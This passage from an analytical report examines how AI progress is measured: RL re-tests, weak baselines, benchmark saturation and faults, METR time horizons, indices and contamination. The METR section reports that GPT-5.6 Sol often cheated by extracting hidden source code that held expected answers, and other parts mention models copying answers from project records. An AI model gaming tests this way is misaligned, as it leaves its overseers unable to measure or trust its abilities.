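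*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separately re-tested some of the same models and got similar results.

| Model | AIME 2024, as reported | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7% | – | 22.3% |
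| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 30.3% |

Open-RS3's gain almost disappeared in the re-test. ProRL, a much longer training run from the same starting model, held up far better. Its developers reported 48.1% on AIME 2024, and Tu and colleagues measured 45.6%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues are somewhat too harsh when they argue that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the starting model's own scores, because that range describes single runs. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much, so STILL-3's lead of 6 points is about 2.6 times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. On AIME 2025, though, the lead is less than 2 points.

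RL did more for models that hadn't already learned to reason from R1's answers. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although its AIME 2025 score barely changed. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored higher on MATH-500, at 82.9%. Among the RL models, only Open Reasoner Zero beat its instruction-tuned counterpart by a wide margin, on five of the six benchmarks.

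The most reliable gains came from fine-tuning on reasoning traces written by stronger models. OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model. But this is distillation, so the gains mainly reflect weaker models catching up with stronger ones.

Re-testing a model also doesn't show whether repeating the training would give the same result. A recipe could have produced a good model by chance, and that model would still score well in every re-test.

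### Weak baselines

A developer can report a large gain by measuring it from a baseline that is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared RL papers for this problem. In most of them, the reported score before RL was well below the score that Alibaba or Hochlehnert and colleagues had published for the same model. In several, even the reported score after RL was lower than that published score.

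One of the seven was the study of spurious rewards, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained baseline. Using their figure, the gain from correct rewards falls from about 29 points to about 14, and the gain from random rewards from 21 to about 6.

That correction may go too far, because the trained model might also have scored higher in the better setup. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and didn't re-run the trained models. Their audit is good evidence that the papers failed to establish their gains, but it can't show that there were none.

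A baseline can be too low because of formatting. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 10.7% when the grader required a particular answer format and 62.9% when the grader accepted others. Training that taught the model only the format could add more than 50 points to its score with the stricter grader.

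A model can also raise its benchmark score by guessing. Tu and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained to reason with RL left only 63. On the questions that both models attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. If a benchmark counted missing answers as wrong, the second model's score would rise with every correct guess.

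*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler method, in which the model samples many answers and then learns to imitate the correct ones. The researchers used 27 training runs to find good settings for the simpler method and a single published recipe for GRPO. This is a sensible safeguard because a win for GRPO couldn't be blamed on a badly tuned baseline, but a win for the simpler method might come from the extra tuning.

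The problem also occurs outside language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers made the standard methods look worse than they were.

### Different fixes for the same fault

Some techniques with different names are nearly the same. RLOO, for example, works like GRPO, except that it compares each rollout only with the average of the others. In the earlier example, with three correct rollouts out of eight, RLOO gives a correct rollout 1 − 2/7, or 0.714, rather than 0.625, and a wrong one −0.429 rather than −0.375. Both RLOO values are exactly 8/7 of the GRPO values, so before any further scaling, using RLOO just makes the training step slightly larger. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, tells readers to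 expect only a modest difference.

The guide treats most GRPO variants as fixes for particular faults, such as answers that grow too long or too many problems on which every rollout gets the same reward. A fix helps only if the run has the fault. Suppose one fault lowers a model's score by 6 points, and three papers each present a technique that recovers 5 of them. The reported gains add up to 15 points, but a developer who uses all three techniques can't gain more than 6.

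*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested common techniques separately, with the same software, on two sizes of Qwen3, using both base models and versions that Alibaba had already post-trained.

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did little or hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Not dividing rewards by their standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| Letting unlikely tokens become more probable faster ("clip-higher") | Post-trained models | Base models |
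| Giving every token equal weight, rather than every answer | Base models | Post-trained models |
| Ignoring answers cut off by the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens |

The first row shows why the setting matters. On easy problems, nearly all the rewards soon become identical, so their standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the updates. If half of the rewards are 1 and half are 0, the division doubles each reward's difference from the average. If 99% are 1, it multiplies each difference by about 10, which can destabilize training. On hard problems, the rewards stay mixed, so this fault never arises.

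These results help explain why papers give contradictory advice, but they cover only mathematics and one family of models. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also attribute conflicting claims about RL to how well the starting model already suits the task.

Liu and colleagues also found that a simple algorithm with two well-chosen techniques beat both GRPO and DAPO. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine recipes for small models from January to October 2025, most of which combine several techniques. He, Qu and colleagues instead used plain GRPO with fixed settings and clip-higher to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepScaleR started from. The trained model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.1% for ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe. On a second starting model, the same settings gave 64.3%, against 63.8% for the best competing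 recipe.

He and colleagues say that their recipe needed half as much compute, but this is a rough estimate. It assumes that every rollout reached the maximum length and that the rival recipes discarded half of their rollouts. If the rival recipes discarded none, the compute budgets are about equal.

When He and colleagues added a standard penalty for very long answers to their recipe, its AIME 2024 score fell from 55% to 50%. Adding a more lenient answer checker, also a standard technique, lowered it further to 45%. DAPO uses the same penalty successfully, so techniques can cancel each other's benefits as well as overlap. This agrees with the ScaleRL finding that most components could be removed from the finished recipe without changing its ceiling.

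### Results that nobody publishes

Suppose 20 groups each try a change to a recipe that has no real effect, and chance gives their measured gains a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the luckiest group will measure a gain of 5 or 6 points, and that group is the most likely to write a paper. Nobody knows how many failed attempts lie behind the published RL techniques, so readers can't correct for this selection.

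Selection can also happen within a paper. For each method, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports the best of roughly 18 to 31 saved versions of the model, chosen on the same tests used for the published scores. The paper acknowledges that this inflates the scores, possibly by different amounts for different methods.

The comparison by Tu and colleagues fits this pattern. Six of the seven reported scores on AIME 2024, which developers most like to advertise, were higher than the re-tested ones, compared with only two of seven on the other benchmarks. This is only suggestive, because the sample is small and some developers used a different scoring method.

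Research on game-playing agents had the same problem earlier. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2021 analysis of the Atari 100k benchmark found that, with five runs per game, a useless change looked beneficial about half the time. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once the analysis accounted for uncertainty.

More training runs would help, but they are expensive. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and with 19 modified versions of it. None was significantly better than the original. But each had only five runs, and the original's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. After the correction for 19 comparisons, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more. Even one version's 4.1-point lead was not significant.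 The experiment therefore rules out large gains from these modifications, but not small ones.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) uses a stronger design, with comparisons registered in advance, the same compute budget for both methods and 12 to 36 seeds per comparison. This design was feasible because the models had at most 4 billion parameters and a typical run took less than three hours.

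### What small experiments can and can't settle

Developers of large models could reply that these re-tests miss the most important improvements, because some techniques may help only in large models or long runs. In Li's experiments, a DPO variant called SimPO was the worst of the five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% on GSM8K, and the best of those tested at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Part of the reversal came from answer format, and Li didn't test GRPO at the larger size, so the result suggests that rankings from small models may not hold for larger ones, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

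The number of rollouts per problem is a better example. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found only a marginal gain from raising it from 4 to 8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that far more rollouts worked better in longer runs, and saw a similar pattern with two algorithms other than GRPO. Harm can also appear late, as in the JustRL experiments, where the length penalty made little difference until about 2,000 steps into training.

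The reply is a good reason not to extrapolate from small re-tests to leading models. But it doesn't make the published gains that failed re-testing more credible, because those gains were also measured on small models.

Leading companies also have little reason to publish their best methods, and outsiders can't re-test methods they have never seen. The open literature may therefore overstate the value of the techniques it contains while leaving out more valuable ones, and nobody outside the companies can tell which error is larger.

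The open literature can establish a minimum gain from RL for particular small models. In the evaluation by He and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model averaged 37.7% on the nine mathematics benchmarks. DeepScaleR reached 44.9% in February 2025, and JustRL reached 54.9% in November. RL could therefore improve the same starting model by at least 17 points.

Those 17 points don't give a rate of algorithmic progress, because compute rose along with the score. JustRL generated about 9.0 million rollouts and DeepScaleR about 1.8 million. To separate the effect of the recipe from that of compute, someone would have to continue DeepScaleR's recipe to 9 million rollouts and see how much of the 10-point difference remained. The JustRL result suggests that little might remain, at least for mathematics at this model size, since a nearly plain version of GRPO did as well as the more elaborate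 recipes once it ran for long enough.

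## How long does a benchmark stay usable?

The hardest public benchmarks of the past two years stayed useful for roughly eight to eighteen months. By then the best models had come close to full marks, or auditors had found too many faulty problems. To measure a rate of progress over several years, researchers need a test on which the oldest model scores well above 0% and the newest well below 100%. No single benchmark for leading models has lasted that long. Some researchers therefore measure tasks by how long they take people, or combine many benchmarks into one index. Both scales last longer, but neither gives a precise rate for the strongest models.

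### Small differences near full marks

Ho and Berg turned scores into compute by reading an S-shaped curve backwards. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the share of problems a model solves divided by the share it fails. A score of 50% has odds of 1, 90% has odds of 9 and 98% has odds of 49. If q is the steepness of their curve, two scores correspond to a compute ratio of

F₂/F₁ = (odds₂/odds₁)^(1/q).

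In the earlier invented example, nine times the compute raised the score from 50% to 75%. The odds tripled, so q is 0.5 and the compute ratio is the square of the odds ratio.

| Score | Compute, relative to a score of 50% | Increase in compute implied by one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1x | 1.08x |
| 90% | 81x | 1.26x |
| 98% | 2,401x | 4.1x |

At 100% the odds are infinite, and so is the compute.

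On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, very few answers can decide such an estimate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so scores normally cover the other 41 and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. In OpenAI's results, which the software company Vellum reproduces, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Those scores correspond to 30, 36 and 40 problems. On the invented curve, the six problems between the two Claude models imply 7x more compute, while the four between Fable 5.1 and Astra imply 31x. The second figure would also be about 7x if Astra had missed one more problem, and the curve would give no finite figure if Astra had solved all 41.

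A difference of one problem could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four of them were the same.

### From a few per cent to nearly all

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
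| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 3% (May 2025) | above 90% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports the early Tier 4 score, which OpenAI's o4-mini achieved. Most other leading models scored zero, so they can't be placed on a curve. The test could therefore separate leading models well for less than 14 months. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 13%, and Claude Fable 5, released the following June, scored 87.8%.

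Benchmark developers respond with harder tests, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. If the best score rises from 10% to 90% on each new test, the charts look alike whether the later tests are slightly or vastly harder.

Even a new benchmark can give two very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test. With a second harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the higher score as near saturation. On the invented curve, changing the harness would count as a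 350,000-fold gain in training compute, although nobody had retrained the model.

Both scores are legitimate, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* argues, because each describes a different complete system. The standard harness is better for comparing models over time. A trend line that used it for older models and the specialised harness for Astra would be worthless.

Smaller differences in setup are common. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that changing only the software around the model moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also found that outside hosting companies tend to run newly released open models less reliably than established models. Early tests of a new model can therefore understate its ability and the rate of progress.

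### Faulty problems

Suppose a benchmark marks correct answers wrong on 5% of its problems. A model that scores 90% has then solved 90% of the problems out of the 95% that are valid. Its odds of solving a valid problem are 18 to 1, but the raw score implies 9 to 1, so an analyst unaware of the faults would underestimate the model's compute by a factor of four. At a score of 50%, the same faults change the estimate by a factor of only about 1.2. Faults that hardly affect comparisons between weak models can therefore make comparisons between strong models unreliable. They are also hard to notice early, because a faulty problem looks like a hard one when every model fails both.

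FrontierMath had far more faults than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42%. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4, and its developer might have wrongly concluded that its training recipe had reached its limit.

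The correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Repairing the test therefore explains part of the rise from 6.3% to 97.6%, but it can only be a small part, because o4-mini's 6.3% amounts to three problems, about a tenth of those that never had errors.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects, became unusable in a different way. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. (The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applies this percentage to the whole benchmark, but the faults OpenAI found affect about 82 of the 500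 problems, or 16%.) The audit also showed that leading models from three companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had memorized some of the original repairs.

Memorization and overly narrow tests make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original fix, a model that has memorized that fix passes, while a model that writes a different but correct one fails. The last few points on such a benchmark may reflect memory more than skill.

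OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew its support five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a review by AI agents, with a human researcher making the final decisions, found flaws in 200 of the 731 public tasks, while five software developers found flaws in 249. In one task, the instructions asked for a single space, but the hidden test required two.

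The leading model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the more lenient count, so it must have passed at least 56 that the reviewers called broken. Some tests were too shallow and accepted incomplete solutions, which would explain part of this. Some models had also copied answers from the projects' records of past changes. The faults therefore pushed scores both up and down, so rescaling the scores would not correct the trend.

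OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But independent evidence supports its criticism of SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had dropped the test from its coding index a few weeks earlier because models could game it.

Automatic grading can distort the measured rate of progress even when the benchmark's problems are sound. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four maintainers of software projects judged 296 AI-written changes. Adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected human work, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on SWE-bench Verified. The acceptance rate also rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

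Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of problems. The second score would especially help researchers measure progress, because they could recalculate a trend after finding a fault in the benchmark instead of starting again with a new test.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon is the main attempt to build a lasting scale. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long each task takes them. For each model, it then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time the task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

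The time a task takes a human has no upper limit, so METR can add longer tasks as models improve. The 50% point also lies on the steepest part of the curve, away from the flat end where high scores are hard to interpret. One chart can therefore include both GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

This works only if METR has enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. METR's figures since 2023 imply that horizons double every 131 days, so the two ends of that interval are about 16 months of progress apart. By May, METR was warning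 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Benchmarks with longer tasks take more labor to build. Timing three people on each of thirty 100-hour tasks would take 9,000 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Each doubling of the horizon doubles the hours needed.

Changing the tasks also changes the measured rate. When METR moved to the larger collection, the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so yearly growth in horizons rose from 4.6x to 6.9x. The new figure is within the uncertainty of the old one, but the difference comes mostly from the choice of tasks rather than the models.

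Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models progressed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in those two years compared with later progress.

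The most serious problem so far came in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
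| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

At a doubling time of 131 days, the first and last results are about 20 months of progress apart. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Mythos. The most generous rule puts it far ahead of both. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

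METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

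Even a longer scale for checkable tasks would leave out much of what people want to know. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's internal research tasks show far slower growth between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These data have the considerable advantage of coming from real work, but staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would make progress look slower than it was.

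### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can stay usable longer than the individual benchmarks it combines, because newer benchmarks still distinguish the best models after older ones saturate. But the newest models' scores then depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them.

Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The two scores differ by less than a point, but the interval is almost six points wide. The best score rose by about 12.5 points between August 2025 and June 2026, so at that rate six points represent nearly five months of progress. The index is much more useful for comparing models two years apart than for deciding whether progress sped up last quarter.

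A single score also hides differences between subjects. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Which company's methods appear to be ahead therefore depends on whether one uses the overall score or the software score.

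The mix of benchmarks in an index affects the measured rate of progress as well as the ranking. Suppose ability in mathematics rises by 20 points a year and ability in software by 10. An index that weights them equally rises by 15 points a year. If audits then remove half of the software tests, so that mathematics gets twice the weight of software, the index rises by 16.7 points a year, even though the models are improving at the same rate as before.

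Artificial Analysis ran into a similar problem when it replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index. The Decoder reports that the change raised the score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Anyone tracking the index over time would have to recalculate the older scores with the new test to avoid mistaking the 11-point rise for progress. Separate indices for mathematics and software make such changes easier to spot, but each uses fewer benchmarks, so a single saturated or faulty test distorts it more.

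## Do freshly dated contest problems give a clean measure?

Fresh contest problems give a fairly clean comparison between models tested on the same problems, but a poor measure of progress from year to year. A model can't have memorized a problem first published after its training ended. However, some contests are harder than others, and most have so few problems that chance can easily move a score by ten points. The leading models also solved nearly everything in the main American high-school contests of 2026. Fresh problems are therefore most useful for comparing post-training recipes on small open models.

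### Scores before and after a cutoff

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and labelled each with its date. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen many of the older problems.

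DeepSeek's coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, around when DeepSeek released it. GPT-4o did much worse on those published from November 2023 onwards, just after its stated training cutoff. The different dates are good evidence that comparing scores by publication date detects contamination, because harder problems would have lowered both models' scores in the same month.

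An older model can serve as a control for difficulty. Suppose a model with a September training cutoff scores 60% on problems published before the cutoff and 40% on later ones, while an older model that had seen neither set scores 45% and 42%. The later problems were slightly harder, which explains about 3 points of the newer model's 20-point drop. The other 17 probably come from contamination.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to software repairs. Its system continually collects new tasks from public code projects and checks that each task's tests fail before the original repair and pass after it. The first version of the benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects. Every model uses the same simple agent program and attempts each task five times.

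Researchers compared fresh tasks with SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that OpenAI later retired. Their results for two versions of DeepSeek-V3 show why the choice of test matters when measuring post-training progress.

| Version of DeepSeek-V3 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% |

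The versions came out three months apart, so most of the difference between them is probably post-training. The newer version scored 4.5 points higher on the old benchmark but no higher on fresh tasks. A small real gain on fresh tasks is still possible, because variation between runs alone gives that difference a standard error of 1.7 points.

The large gap between the two columns is weaker evidence of contamination. SWE-rebench selects tasks automatically, so some may be impossible to solve from their descriptions, which would lower both versions' scores. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also concludes that rising scores on the old benchmark increasingly reflect models' exposure to it during training.

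### What a date can't rule out

A model's published cutoff may describe only its pretraining data, but post-training comes later and often uses contest problems. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compares 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with the training set of DAPO, the open RL recipe, and finds that 53 overlap, nearly all from 2022 and 2023. A base model with a 2021 cutoff would appear clean on those two years' contests even if a developer had post-trained it on most of the problems.

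The release date is a safer boundary because post-training has to finish before release. Jain and colleagues use it when a developer hasn't published a cutoff. But a company could update a private model after release without changing its name. MathArena, a project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, reduces this risk by testing models within hours or days of a mathematics contest.

A new problem may also have an old near-copy online. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 from the 2025 HMMT, a university-run tournament. If a model could solve all eight AIME problems only by recalling the copies, its score would be about 27 percentage points too high. The real effect is probably much smaller, because most of the eight were easy problems that a strong model would have solved anyway.

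A model with web access could look up the answer. SWE-rebench turns off web search in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex because the fix for each of its tasks is already public.

### Easier and harder years

Scores can rise sharply even when the models stay the same. The next table compares six models on SWE-rebench tasks from January and February 2026. Most of the January scores come from AI-Radar (2026), and the other figures come from the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard.

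| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 points |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 points |

The organisers had changed the rules as well as the tasks. They removed a limit of 80 steps per task, stopped giving models worked demonstrations and, for some tasks, began to supply the names of functions that the hidden tests call. It isn't possible to tell from the published scores how much of the change came from the new rules and how much from easier tasks. Either way, an analyst who compared an old model's January score with a new model's February score would have seen about 15 points of progress that didn't exist.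 Kimi K2 Thinking also went from leading Kimi K2.5 by 6 points in January to trailing it by 1 in February.

Researchers can correct for such changes with an anchor, an unchanged model that they run on both sets of problems under the same rules. Suppose an anchor scores 60% on a 2025 contest and 40% on the 2026 one. Its odds of solving a problem have fallen from 1.5 to 0.67, so the new contest is harder by a factor of 2.25. A new model that scores 60% in 2026 has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 2.25 gives about 3.4, or a score of 77% on the 2025 contest. That is better than the anchor's 60% in 2025, although the two raw scores are the same.

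The anchor has to be older than both contests. If it had trained on the 2025 problems, its 60% would be too high, the 2026 contest would look harder than it was, and the correction would exaggerate progress. Using several anchors is also better, because one model's score on 30 problems is very uncertain. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, describes a version of this method that resembles the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version uses the results of many models to estimate how each would have scored on contests it wasn't tested on. Outsiders could fit their own version, since Stanford AIMS's *MathArena* page has problem-by-problem results for 104 models.

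Balunovic and colleagues also used human results as a correction, matching the 2024 and 2025 contests by human percentile. A model that equals the top tenth of entrants in one year should then do the same in the other. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, which is less famous and so less likely to be in training data. Contamination is the most likely explanation, and it fits Qwen's apparent memorization of older tests.

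Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, build human results into the scale itself. They copied 584 programming problems from elite contests as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online. Each problem has a difficulty rating, and a human contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. Models get ratings on the same scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different contests. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a rating of 2,116, which put it in the top 1.5% of contestants. It solved 53.5% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, those rated above 3,000. GPT-4o's rating was 592. (OpenAI released o4-mini after the researchers had assembled the problems, so its result isn't strictly clean.)

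Both corrections based on human results assume that the entrants are about equally strong each year and that people and models find the same problems hard. The second assumption is often wrong. In LiveCodeBench Pro, models' ratings vary far more across problem types than people's do. o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1,500 on interactive problems, in which a program has to exchange messages with the judging system.

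Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that a small Qwen model scored 16 out of 42 points on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the same as the median human. On the fourth problem, the median human got all 7 points, while the model got 2. A contest with more problems like the fourth would have been easier for people and harder for this model, so using human scores to correct for difficulty would have made the model look even worse.

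### How much thirty problems can tell

If a model has a probability p of solving each problem and the contest has n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard error of its score is about 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 18 points. A model that scores 50% on this year's contest could easily score 40% or 60% on another contest of the same difficulty.

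Having the model attempt each problem several times only partly reduces the standard error, because extra attempts average out the model's luck on each problem but not the organisers' choice of problems. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and a 10% chance in the other half. The standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and 7.8 with four, and it can't fall below 7.3 however many attempts are made.

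MathArena's published intervals leave out most of this second kind of error. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests in 2025, with an interval of plus or minus 2.4 points. Balunovic and colleagues treated its four answers to each of the 130 problems as 520 independent results. If GPT-5 always solved some problems and always failed the others, the repeated answers would add no information, and the interval would be plus or minus 4.9 points. The correct interval is somewhere between these two widths.

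The published intervals measure only how much the score would change if the same model took the same contests again. The rankings of models on AIME, HMMT and a third contest, CMIMC, had correlations above 0.8, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. That is reassuring for rankings, but the size of a gain still depends on the choice of problems.

The difference is larger for SWE-rebench. The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 65.3% on the February tasks, with a standard error of 0.66 points across its five runs. The model solved 34 of the 57 tasks in every run and 17 in none, so its score hardly varied between runs. If we treat the tasks as a sample of possible software repairs, the standard error is about 6 points, nine times as large. The top 20 entries all scored between 58.0% and 65.3%, so February's tasks alone can't rank them reliably.

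Comparing two models on the same contest is much more precise than comparing them on different ones. Suppose one model solves 12 of 30 problems and another solves the same 12 plus 3 more. The standard error of the 10-point difference is about 5.5 points, because the models differ on only three problems. If they had taken different contests of equal difficulty, the standard error would be almost 13 points. To establish a 10-point difference between scores near 50% on separate contests, researchers would need about 190 problems in each, or more than six years of AIME contests.

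### Nearly perfect scores in 2026

New contests are held every year, but their difficulty is set for people and doesn't rise with the ability of models. Models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on HMMT 2025, and GPT-5 scored 88%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. Contests like these, which grade only the final answer, can no longer separate the strongest models. The problems also weren't strictly fresh for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, two months after both contests.

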